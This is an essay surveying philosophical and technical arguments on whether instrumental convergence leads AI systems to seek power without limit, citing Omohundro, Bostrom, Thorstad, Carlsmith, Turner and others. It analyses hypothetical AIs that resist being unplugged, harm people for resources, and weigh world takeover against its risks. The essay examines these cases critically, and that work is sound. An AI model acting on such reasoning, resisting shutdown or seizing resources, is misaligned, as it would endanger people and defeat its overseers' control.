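# Does instrumental convergence imply unlimited power-seeking?

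## What does instrumental convergence claim, and what would "without limit" mean?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that things such as money, energy, information and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its name and standard definition in 2012. Many arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity start from this claim. If nearly every goal gives a machine some reason to gather power, then even a machine with a harmless-looking goal might compete with people for control of the world. Philosophers disagree about how much this reasoning shows, largely because an agent can have a reason to seek more power and a stronger reason not to.

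### Goals, means and power

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something it wants as a means to something else. Someone who saves up for a violin values the savings instrumentally, and if she wants the violin only to play it, she values the violin instrumentally too. Instrumental values converge when they serve many different ends. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, compares the goal of making diamonds with the goal of making paperclips. The finished products may have almost nothing in common, since a diamond might contain no iron. But making either one takes energy, and the best way to transport that energy is likely to be similar for both.

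Power, in the broad sense used here, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three kinds of power. *Resource control* is command over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions; the President of the United States has more of it than anyone. *Goal-robust* power means being well placed to reach one particular goal even if circumstances change. Of two people taking a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of it, because she can still get there if the bus breaks down. *Goal-agnostic* power means being well placed to achieve many different goals, which is close to the broad sense. Levinstein and Rushing think it predictable that an AI with goals would seek robustness. They find it much less clear that it would seek resource control, which is the kind of power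 that could decide humanity's fate. Showing that an AI would prepare for surprises therefore doesn't show that it would seize the world's resources.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, whatever goals their makers gave them. He reasoned that systems that pursue goals would tend to model their own workings and improve themselves. Self-improvement would lead them to spell out their goals and protect them from change, since a future version with different goals would not pursue the current ones. They would also protect themselves from damage, acquire resources and try to use them efficiently.

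The idea of rationality behind this list comes from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number for how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A chess robot that cares only about winning games, and values each win equally, would prefer a 60 per cent chance of winning 100 games (expected utility 60) to the certainty of winning 50. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) explained that he expected self-improving systems to end up behaving this way because the alternatives waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ever reaching a place it likes better on the whole.

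Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it acquires the subgoal of staying plugged in. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it also acquires the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist. It robs banks to pay for chess books and tutors. It resists an upgrade that would teach it to value checkers, because checkers would take time from chess. The robot's utility function contains no penalty for murder or theft, so it can cause this harm without malice.

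The robot is therefore ruthless because of what its designers left out, and Omohundro thinks they could add it. From the start he defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which makes them defaults but leaves open how strong the counteraction must be. In 2013 he recommended giving machines prosocial goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement like those that restrain human criminals.

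### The inference inside Bostrom's definition

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) disliked the word "drive" because it suggested an inner urge. He noted that filing a tax return serves the purposes of almost everyone in a modern society, but we would hardly say that people have a drive to do it. He defined instrumental convergence by claiming that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred from this that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discussed five candidates: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

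That sentence moves from what would help agents to what they will do. But an agent may not pursue a useful thing if getting it takes too much time or other resources, and Bostrom's commentary describes several limits on what agents would pursue. An agent with no intrinsic wish to live would still care about survival "to some degree". An agent might prefer less knowledge if learning takes too much time or storage. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain. New technology has to be useful enough to justify the resources spent on obtaining it and learning to use it. Bostrom even doubts that agents have the strong general reason to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs that Omohundro's argument would suggest, since an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit an inconsistency loses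 little by keeping it.

Bostrom describes a case in which an agent would give up almost nothing to gain more resources. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, with no serious rivals and the technology to build space probes that copy themselves. By launching a single successful probe, it could gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe. Even slight benefits would justify this expansion, so Bostrom concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would make unlimited resource acquisition worth pursuing. He allows that this could be true even of an agent that wants only 32 paperclips, provided it gives up nothing relevant to get the extra resources. For agents that lack such technology or have competitors of similar strength, he thinks further acquisition may often not be worthwhile.

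So Bostrom's "unlimited" depends on the agent giving up almost nothing it cares about when it acquires more resources. In his example, an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi loses nothing by that standard when its computing centres displace a city. It might cooperate with people for as long as that yielded more decimals, but Bostrom warns that it would turn on them as soon as it expected to get more by destroying the human species.

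### Three claims of increasing strength

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's sentence into two claims. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad then adds a third claim that is not in Bostrom's definition. According to this claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results.

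Thorstad accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits to compromising these values now and then, but he would not abandon them even for a large gain. Assuming that he would get away with it rules out the fear of prison, which any selfish agent would share, and leaves only the things he cares about for their own sake as reasons not to rob the bank.

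Thorstad and the chess robot could both use the money from the same crime, but they make opposite choices because their other values differ. Goal Realization is about how a resource relates to one goal, and an agent usually has several. To infer Goal Pursuit from it, we need to know something about all of the agent's goals and how it weighs them against each other.

Much of the literature moves quickly between the two claims. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) define the thesis purely in terms of usefulness. They point out that an AI built to prove theorems could spend money on research assistants or on computers to search for proofs. They then say that, given the thesis, we might expect sufficiently advanced goal-directed systems to pursue such subgoals. That is reasonable as a rough expectation. It holds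 best for a system that has a single goal and judges every downside by its effect on that goal, because no other goal weighs against pursuing the subgoals.

However, having several goals doesn't by itself keep an AI from seeking power at people's expense. An AI that wanted to calculate decimals of pi and make paperclips would have two uses for a power station, and no more concern for the people who depend on it than if it had only one of those goals. Thorstad's example works because some of his goals count *against* robbing the bank. His point applies to machines only if they also have goals that count against such actions, and if those goals have enough weight. We don't know whether AI systems will turn out that way, and we can't settle it from the definition of instrumental convergence.

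The step from Goal Pursuit to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit raises a different problem, which is how far agents would pursue a goal. Most people pursue money, but few do so at great expense to others, and fewer still want to rule the world. Poor odds of success are part of the reason, but Thorstad thinks most people also find the idea of ruling the world unappealing in itself.

Even an agent with no moral scruples can have reason to stop seeking power early. Levinstein and Rushing describe a great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving important theorems. She needs to stay alive, she needs some money for food and shelter, and she would cross the street to pick up another $10 million. But she may well refuse to spend a large part of her life getting rich, because that would leave her less time for mathematics. They suggest that most people would likewise accept an easy $10 million,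 but many would avoid becoming president, even though the presidency brings far more control over resources. Being president gets in the way of playing professional baseball, for example, or living unobserved. The usefulness of power therefore gives an agent a reason to seek it, but how much it seeks depends on what it would have to give up to get more.

### What "without limit" could mean

Power-seeking "without limit" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. To distinguish them, suppose an agent is considering whether to acquire more power. Let *B* be how much better the extra power would serve its goals, and let *C* be the value, to the agent, of everything it would have to give up or damage to get it. An agent that weighs its options this way acquires the power if *B* is greater than *C*. In that case the usefulness of power is decisive,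 meaning that it settles the choice once the agent has weighed everything it values.

The mildest reading, which we can call *no satiation*, is that more power always has some value to the agent. *B* may shrink as the agent grows stronger, but it never reaches zero. Bostrom's superintelligence fits this reading because it keeps sending out probes long after each new one has stopped bringing much benefit.

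*No trade-off* is far stronger. It means that power comes before every other value, so *B* exceeds *C* however large *C* becomes. An agent that wants power only as a means could hardly follow this rule without exception. A chess robot that gathered power forever and never played chess would fail at its own goal. At most, such an agent would plausibly put power before everything except the goal it serves.

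Under the remaining reading, *no restraint*, the agent takes power no matter how much this harms other people, because their losses are missing from *C* or count for too little to change its decision. Omohundro's robot fits this description because its *C* leaves out the losses of the bank's customers. It still makes trade-offs all the time, since robbing banks takes time away from chess and a failed robbery might get it dismantled.

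No satiation can hold without either of the others. Thorstad might always find a use for another dollar, so that *B* never falls to zero, and still never rob a bank, because for him the *C* of a robbery always exceeds *B*. An agent can also lack restraint and want only a little power. A machine that needed just one power station might take the one that keeps a hospital running. The only firm connection is that no trade-off implies no restraint, because if power outranks every other value, it outranks concern for other people too.

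Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is closest to the "no restraint" sense of "without limit". Disempowering humanity would take a great deal of power but a finite amount, so an agent could in principle do it and then want no more. An agent that always wanted more power might still leave humanity alone, because it cared about people or because the attempt would mean giving up too much else. Neither proving nor disproving that machines will always have a use for more power would therefore settle whether Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true.

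### The strong claim in the argument for existential risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out a leading version of the argument in six premises about the period up to 2070, each assuming the ones before it: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems; (3) systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway; (4) some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with high impact (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in all); (5) this scales up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction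 of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith first put the probability that all six hold at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 at more than 10 per cent. On Thorstad's reading, instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4, because power is useful for many goals and it is hard to find useful goals for which it is worthless. Thorstad thinks premise 5 requires the strong claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved about reward-maximizing agents establish it. Carlsmith's wording does allow for a weaker claim, since he speaks of power-seeking that scales "in aggregate", and many systems that each took a moderate share of power could together disempower humanity even if none set out to. They would still have to keep taking power at people's expense, and Carlsmith's later work considers whether an agent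 would prefer that to its best alternative.

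## How much power is worth acquiring for a given goal?

The case for endless accumulation is strongest for an agent whose goal can never be completed. Pi has infinitely many decimals, so an AI that wants only to calculate them always has a use for another computer. Bostrom rejects the suggestion that such an AI, having no one to impress, would seek only enough hardware to run its own mind. Self-copying probes could gather more resources easily, and those resources would be worth having because a mature technology could use almost any matter or energy to advance almost any goal.

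The goal need not be large. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences around it, or to build computers that work out better ways of arranging it. Impatience wouldn't obviously stop the expansion either. An agent that discounts the future counts gains and losses for less the later they come. It would give almost no weight today to the resources a probe will gather 100 million years from now, but also almost none to the resources used to launch the probe at that time. Bostrom allows that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from developing the technology. Once the probes are flying, he expects them to stop only when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried the remaining matter out of reach.

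*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns this reasoning into a theorem. Its model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's actions in each region can use up or produce resources. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that produces more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get outside a region without using that region's resources. Let *Δ* be the largest difference that the region's own condition could make to the agent's utility. If a cheap lunch in the region would let the agent get more than *u* + *Δ* elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If the agent doesn't care about the region's condition, *Δ* is zero, so any improvement elsewhere is enough.

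"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a toy universe made of bits, where an agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, destroying it permanently, to get one unit of energy, which is enough to turn a zero into a one. If there are enough zeros elsewhere to convert, the agent burns all the bits in a region it doesn't care about, or all but one. In a region it does care about, it burns bits or turns them into ones, leaving at most one zero. So even if the agent cares about a region, it may not leave it alone. People living there would be safe only if the agent valued something close to what they value.

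The theorem assumes that the extra resources are worth more to the agent than anything it could lose in the region. This is the condition *B* > *C* from the previous section, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it holds. The model also leaves out delay, one of the most common drawbacks of gathering resources. Its utility function scores only the final state of the universe, and the agent chooses when to stop, so a plan that gathers resources for a thousand years before doing anything useful scores as well as a quick one that ends in the same state. For some goals, though, delay matters. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources on the way would delay the milk.

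### When to stop

Gaining power takes time and effort that an agent could use for other things, and it may also involve risk. The marginal value of power is how much better one more unit would serve the agent's goals. The agent does best to keep acquiring power until that value falls to what the same time, risk and resources would yield elsewhere. Like Levinstein and Rushing's mathematician, Gallow is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the time it would take is worth more to him than the money, and he would probably fail.

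Jason Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, applies the same test to machines. He considers an AI that would use up another star's energy to make an already near-certain success slightly more certain, and calls this a spectacularly bad return on investment. He argues that people have no economic incentive to build such systems and good reason to build ones that understand return on investment. This is some evidence about what developers will aim for, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do if training had left it with a goal nobody intended. Using up the star seems wasteful to us because we can think of better uses for it, but an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has no better use for it.

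The comparison with "elsewhere" also restrains an agent only when it has to choose between the Earth and elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that even though there is far more sunlight to collect in the asteroid belt, a powerful AI able to take resources from both places will do so, unless stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields.

### A worked example

How far the rule takes an agent depends heavily on its circumstances, as a simple example shows. (The example and its arithmetic are the author's own.) An agent has *T* years. It spends the first *s* of them only growing its resources, at a rate *g*, and the rest pursuing its goal at a pace proportional to what it has gathered. If its starting resources yield one unit of success a year, its total is

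(*T* − *s*) × e^(*gs*)

where e^(*gs*) is the factor by which *s* years of steady growth multiply the resources. One more year of growth costs the agent a year's output. In exchange, it raises the output of every remaining year by roughly the fraction *g*, which is worth *g*(*T* − *s*) years' output in all. The gain equals the cost when *T* − *s* = 1/*g*, so the total is highest at *s* = *T* − 1/*g*. If that number is zero or less, the agent should start on its goal at once.

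At a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, 1/*g* is ten years. An agent with a century accumulates for 90 years and then works for ten, for a total of about 81,000. Its total would have been 100 if it had started working immediately. An agent with 12 years accumulates for two of them, which raises its total only from 12 to about 12.2. An agent with ten years or fewer doesn't accumulate at all. The table gives the best number of years to spend accumulating at other growth rates.

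| Growth per year | 10-year horizon | 12-year horizon | 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 10% | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 98 |

The agent might have a second final value, such as the company of friends, that is worth *w* a year but only in years when the agent isn't accumulating. The total then becomes (*T* − *s*) × (e^(*gs*) + *w*). At 10 per cent growth and with 12 years to live, the agent does best not to accumulate at all if *w* is above 0.2, a fifth of the first goal's yield in the opening year. With 100 years to live, *w* has to reach about 905.

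In the long-lived case, the change is also abrupt. At a *w* of 900, the agent still accumulates power for nearly 89 years, and at 910 it doesn't accumulate any. A compromise such as 40 years would be worse than either, because the agent would give up decades of friendship and stop before its power had grown enough to make up for them. So an agent can care a good deal about other things and still spend most of a long life acting as if it wanted only power.

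Bostrom's superintelligence has an advantage over this agent because it can keep calculating decimals while its probes travel. Suppose that growth at 10 per cent took only a hundredth of the agent's effort and left the rest for its goal. The best stopping point would then be *T* − 0.01/*g*, and even the agent with 12 years would keep accumulating until about five weeks before the end. But accumulation that takes little effort can still have other drawbacks. If the agent had to give up all of its second value while accumulating, a *w* of about 1.2 would be enough to prevent accumulation.

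This helps with a dispute about whether gaining power will have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow reports that people have told him in conversation that it will, and that we should therefore expect a superintelligence to gather resources. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about downsides like the loss of friendship, since intelligence alone doesn't determine how much an agent minds losing something. But technology can raise the growth rate and reduce the effort for agents with very different goals, and Bostrom's argument relies mainly on those effects. In the example, whether an agent accumulates power for most of its life or not at all depends on its horizon, its growth rate and the weight of whatever else it would have to give up, and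 we can't work out any of these from the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

### Putting it off for ever

The best stopping point, *T* − 1/*g*, moves later as the horizon gets longer, and an agent with no horizon never reaches it. At 10 per cent growth, delaying the start by another year loses a year's output, but the faster pace makes up the loss in less than ten years and stays ahead permanently. The same is true of every later year, so an agent that followed this reasoning would gather computers forever and never calculate any decimals.

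Economists ran into the problem while studying how much of its output a nation should save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* describes this as Frank Ramsey's practical question. If future people count as much as present people, a country could seemingly always do more good by reinvesting its income than by consuming it. The economist Tjalling Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", as Rendall notes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*.

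Patience alone does not create the trap, however. In a model of saving and growth, Koopmans compared positive, zero and negative discount rates and found that zero was the smallest for which an optimal path exists, so a society in that model could give the future equal weight and still have a best plan. Diminishing returns can prevent the trap. Potužák observes that if people saved nearly all their income, the stock of capital would grow so large that the return on adding to it should eventually fall. In terms of the worked example, this would mean that *g* shrinks as the agent gets richer, until waiting is no longer worthwhile.

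*Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) presents a growth model with limited resources in which the amount of capital agents accumulate depends on their patience. Very patient agents prioritise investment over consumption until capital reaches its maximum, which takes a finite time, and then consume at a steady level indefinitely. Beyond a certain threshold of impatience, capital and consumption decline over time. Extremely impatient agents invest nothing and quickly run their capital down.

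Turnpike theorems, which Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow named in 1958, describe something similar for plans with a fixed end date. A driver on a long trip will go out of her way to join the motorway and leave it only near her destination. Likewise, an economy with a distant target does best to spend most of the time close to its fastest path of balanced growth, whatever mix of goods it has to end up with. The agent in the worked example behaves in much the same way: at 10 per cent growth, it stops accumulating ten years before the end, whether the plan lasts 100 years or 1,000. In related models where the aim is to consume well throughout, capital and consumption hold steady for the long middle stretch, so a long horizon doesn't by itself mean that an agent should spend most of its time accumulating.

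The pi-calculating AI would not literally wait forever either. Its resources can't keep growing exponentially because nothing travels faster than light, and Bostrom assumes that an agent's resources can grow only polynomially, for instance with the cube of time. Eventually the agent has nothing more to reach and so no reason to keep waiting, but that point may be so distant that it offers little reassurance to anyone in the agent's way.

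Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that generations who gave the future equal weight could get stuck in endless saving. He thinks the real difficulty is that we can't foresee the end of the world. Not knowing the end date can favour either acting now or waiting. Suppose (again as the author's own arithmetic) that an agent faces a fixed risk of destruction each year and that its resources grow by 10 per cent a year. If the risk is 12 per cent, waiting lowers its expected resources, so the agent starts on its goal at once. If the risk is 2 per cent, its expected resources rise by about 8 per cent with every year of delay, so it keeps waiting, even though it is practically certain to be destroyed before it has achieved anything.

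### Do means inherit limits from their ends?

A much older view holds that an agent that accumulates forever has forgotten what its tools are for. In Book I of the *Politics*, chapters 8 to 10, Aristotle distinguishes acquiring what a household needs from making money for its own sake. The wealth a household needs is a stock of tools for living well, and no craft needs tools that are unlimited in number or size. Medicine seeks health without limit, but a doctor needs only the instruments that health requires. Money-making has no such limit, because money has become its end. Aristotle recalls Midas, who would have starved because everything he touched turned to gold. He attributes the mistake to people who care about living rather than living well. Their desires are unlimited, so they want unlimited means to satisfy them.

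This fits the agent that never stops saving fairly well, but not the agent in Bostrom's argument. For Aristotle, the end limits how many tools are worth having, so his point restrains only agents whose goals can be met with limited resources. An AI that calculates pi can treat its computers purely as tools, without Midas's confusion, and still need more of them because it always has more digits to calculate.

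Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* ("terminal" means "final"), look for limits on power-seeking in how the means to a goal affect each other. They imagine someone who only cares about baking a chocolate cake. She wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But she has no cocoa, and fetching some is only a means to the cake, so she must not melt the oven or smash the eggs while she does it, because she still needs them. A means therefore comes with unstated constraints against spoiling the other means to the same end.

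Wentworth and Lorell then imagine a restaurant where several chefs share the goal of keeping the business successful. A chef baking a cake there doesn't know what the next customers will order, so she avoids wasting anything that might be useful for other dishes. She also puts the eggs back where her colleagues will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost every task in the kitchen. If the cake were her final goal, she might grab them all, but because it is only a means, she tries to keep them available to everyone. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people understand, correct and stop it. They propose that an AI might have no final goal and consist of instrumental goals "all the way up". It would avoid getting in the way of whatever is useful for most purposes, and so it would mostly avoid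 getting in the way of people.

In the discussion below the post, one reader explained the cake differently, saying that the higher goal has produced several subgoals and none is important enough to override the rest. Another compared the arrangement to a market inside a single mind, with prices for iron ore and robot-hours. The price of an egg would reflect its value in its best other use, so a chef who respected the prices would be following the marginal rule. On either account, the chef holds back because the other dishes are valuable to the restaurant, and she would have no reason to spare an egg that no other dish needed.

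The most obvious objection, that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, is therefore a serious one. Wentworth and Lorell admit that a chef devoted to the restaurant might happily ruin a taxi driver in another city, and a reader added that her constraints do little to keep the kitchen habitable for cockroaches. Wentworth and Lorell hope that agents with very different final goals face similar constraints, so that an AI could respect them without knowing whose goals it was protecting. When another reader predicted that such an AI would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, the reply was that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with a wide variety of other plans. Nobody has yet shown that such a common set of constraints exists, and Wentworth and Lorell list defining it as future research.

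Conflict makes the common set harder to find. In war or law enforcement, the purpose of a plan is often to obstruct the other side, and each side first destroys what is most useful to its opponent. Even a friendly kitchen needs exceptions, since a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation ruins everyone's plans for the month to serve the shared goal. One critic suspected that strict constraints would either paralyse an AI or leave loopholes, and preferred an AI that stops to ask a human before doing something unusual. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, groups the proposal with attempts to make AI systems minimize their impact on the world. He objects that such methods can't separate good advice from manipulation, because both change what people go on to do.

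A further objection, from a reader of the post, is that other agents' goals stop constraining an AI once it is strong enough to get its way regardless of what anyone else does. That seems right if the AI leaves people's resources alone only because those people might be useful to it. It would not follow if engineers had made the AI care about leaving those resources alone whether or not doing so was useful. But then the AI would have a final value after all, and its restraint would depend on how much weight that value had against everything it could do with the resources.

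## Does a goal that can be fully met put a ceiling on power-seeking?

An AI that calculates pi always has more digits to find, but many goals have an end. A goal is satiable if an agent can meet it fully, or almost fully, with limited resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that an agent with such a goal might not stop once it has done the job. He imagines an AI that only has to make a few paperclips and takes over the world. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, uses ten paperclips, and Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) uses "at least one paperclip", but the argument is the same.

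Suppose the AI makes its paperclip on the first day. Its camera could still be faulty, its memory could be corrupt, or someone could melt the paperclip down. The AI can check again, make spares and post guards, and each precaution makes success slightly more likely. No amount of checking makes it completely certain, so more power always improves its chances, and an AI that values nothing else has no reason to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI that only wants to paint a particular car red to spend extra energy making sure that the car is red and to build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue.

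### How much is left to gain

Bostrom's mechanism works, but it adds very little utility. An agent's utility is bounded if there is a limit to how much it can value any outcome. For the paperclip AI, that limit is the value of being certain that it has its paperclip. If the chance that it has failed is one in a million, perfect control over the world can at most reduce that chance to zero. The benefit of more power, *B*, is therefore at most a millionth of the goal's full value. If the AI would have to give up anything worth more to it than that, the loss would outweigh the benefit of using the whole planet for extra checking.

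Carlsmith uses a rival value of this kind in his reply to Bostrom. Suppose you care about making a single paperclip and about spending the next week with your family. To take over the world so that you could recheck the paperclip, you would have to leave home for a month of hacking and building infrastructure. You could easily prefer to stay home, make the paperclip and be slightly less sure it exists.

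Even without a family, the AI has its paperclip to lose. Carlsmith points out that the plan looks much less appealing if it carries a 1 per cent chance that someone shuts the AI down and destroys its only paperclip. On the figures above, the expected loss from that risk is up to 10,000 times what the AI could gain from perfect control. Takeover would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the paperclip in the attempt were smaller than the chance that the AI was wrong to think it had one.

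Carlsmith concludes that Bostrom must be imagining a takeover with almost no downside for the AI. If there is no downside at all, a gain of a millionth is enough to justify the takeover, just as slight benefits were enough to justify sending out Bostrom's space probes. A defender of Bostrom can also suppose that the AI is so powerful that it can conquer the world without missing its week at home. Carlsmith accepts that such an AI would be extremely dangerous, but he notes that each reply like this assumes still greater powers. We learn little from these replies about AI systems that are strong enough to try a takeover but might fail.

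The bound also depends on how likely the AI already is to succeed. If engineers are about to switch it off before it has made its first paperclip, its chance of failure is close to one, and control over the world could be worth nearly the goal's full value. The wording of the goal matters too, because an AI that must keep a car red until the end of time, rather than make it red by Friday, faces billions of years in which something could go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares mention aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. An AI that had to defend something against them would still have a lot to gain from more power.

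A ceiling may also be too high to protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an AI could be satisfied with a single galaxy and still compete with us for it. Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems might strip the Earth first, because it would start here. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. So a goal that can be fully met protects people only if the AI can meet it without taking what they need or seeing them as a threat.

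If much of the danger comes from what the AI still lacks, developers could try to supply it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, 2026) argues that they should do this for unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy. For example, if an AI wanted a high score from whatever grades its work, developers could give it one after each task unless they caught it behaving dangerously. Mallen compares such preferences to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person, although almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat.

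Mallen would pay the AI with a cheap reward that, if guaranteed, it values about as much as a 99 per cent chance of its favourite cheap outcome. An AI with no other unintended preferences should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it were 95 per cent confident of payment, it would need a chance of success above about 94 per cent. However, it is hard to find out what an AI wants. When Mallen tried the procedure on the language model Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. Mallen doesn't know how much to trust such answers, and he doesn't expect such payments to restrain an AI that is vastly more powerful than humanity.

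### Settling for good enough

The paperclip AI keeps checking because it looks for the best available plan. A satisficer instead accepts any option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the idea to describe how people decide when they can't compare every possibility. An AI that accepted any plan with a 99 per cent chance of producing a paperclip could make one and stop.

However, a satisficer could still take over the world. If conquest also gives a 99 per cent chance of a paperclip, it is good enough too, and a satisficer may pick any plan that is good enough. Alexander Turner argued in *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) that, for most goals, satisficers will tend to choose power. He attributed this to retargetability, which is how easily a different goal would redirect an agent towards different outcomes. Satisficers can have this property as well as maximizers.

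An example made up for this report shows why. An agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Two of the four outcomes are good enough, but we don't know which two. If the agent picks at random between those two, the chance that its choice requires staying on is three in four, averaged over all possible pairs. The chance is the same if one or three outcomes are good enough. Power keeps more outcomes within reach, so more of the good enough outcomes tend to require it.

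This is a good reason not to rely on satisficing alone, but the result depends on how the agent chooses. The agent in the example treats all acceptable outcomes alike, however hard they are to reach. If it considered ordinary actions first and took the first acceptable one, it would settle on buying some wire and bending it before it considered conquest. Also, a tendency to stay switched on, averaged over many possible goals, falls far short of a tendency to disempower humanity.

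Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could build a reliably unambitious AI. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they grant that a lazier AI would put less effort into outmanoeuvring its programmers, but they think it would be hard to make a system that is extremely smart and also can't be bothered to reshape the world. *Can we just make it lazy?* adds that companies have little incentive to try, because users don't want an AI to be lazy about their requests. Users do want effort in general, but Crawford's point about return on investment counts against endless rechecking. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that training would fail to instil the intended disposition is harder to answer, and it applies to every proposal in this section.

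Quantilizers, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deal more directly with how an agent chooses an action. The designer starts with a set of ordinary actions, such as those a competent person might take, each with a probability. The quantilizer ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top portion, say the best 1 per cent, in proportion to those probabilities. It doesn't automatically take the top-ranked action, which might be a strange one that no person would choose.

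A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction *q* of ordinary actions can make any kind of harm at most 1/*q* times as likely as it is among ordinary actions as a whole. Suppose that one in a million ordinary actions would start a takeover. Even if all of these are in the top 1 per cent, a quantilizer sampling from that 1 per cent has a one in 10,000 chance of picking one.

But a small risk adds up over many decisions. If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, 10,000 independent decisions would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one. A commenter on the forum post *Laziness in AI* also objects that a quantilizer can't do anything particularly complex or clever. Designers can make it more capable by sampling from a smaller top fraction of actions, but this weakens the guarantee and brings the system closer to a maximizer. Quantilizers therefore suit work that needs only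 good human performance, and developers who want superhuman results have an incentive to use something else.

### A small share for certain

An agent can be content with little even if its goal can never be fully met, provided each extra unit of resources matters much less to it than the one before. Suppose two agents each have a choice between 1 per cent of all resources for certain and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of everything and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. Both value having everything at 1 and having nothing at 0.

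Suppose two agents can each choose between a guaranteed 1 per cent of the universe's resources and a 50 per cent chance of getting all of them, with nothing otherwise. The first agent's utility is linear in resources, so it values the guaranteed share at 0.01 and the gamble at 0.5, and it gambles. The second agent's dissatisfaction starts at 1 and halves with every 0.1 per cent of resources it receives. The guaranteed share halves it ten times, to about 0.001, so that share is worth about 0.999. The gamble is still worth only about 0.5, so the second agent takes the guaranteed share, even though it would always like more and in that sense never reaches satiation.

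The agent avoids the gamble because it gets diminishing returns. Economists call such an agent risk-averse, although it may not dislike uncertainty itself and may simply maximize expected utility. It also declines the gamble only if someone offers it the sure share. If the alternative is nothing, the agent compares 0.5 with 0 and gambles, as the linear agent does.

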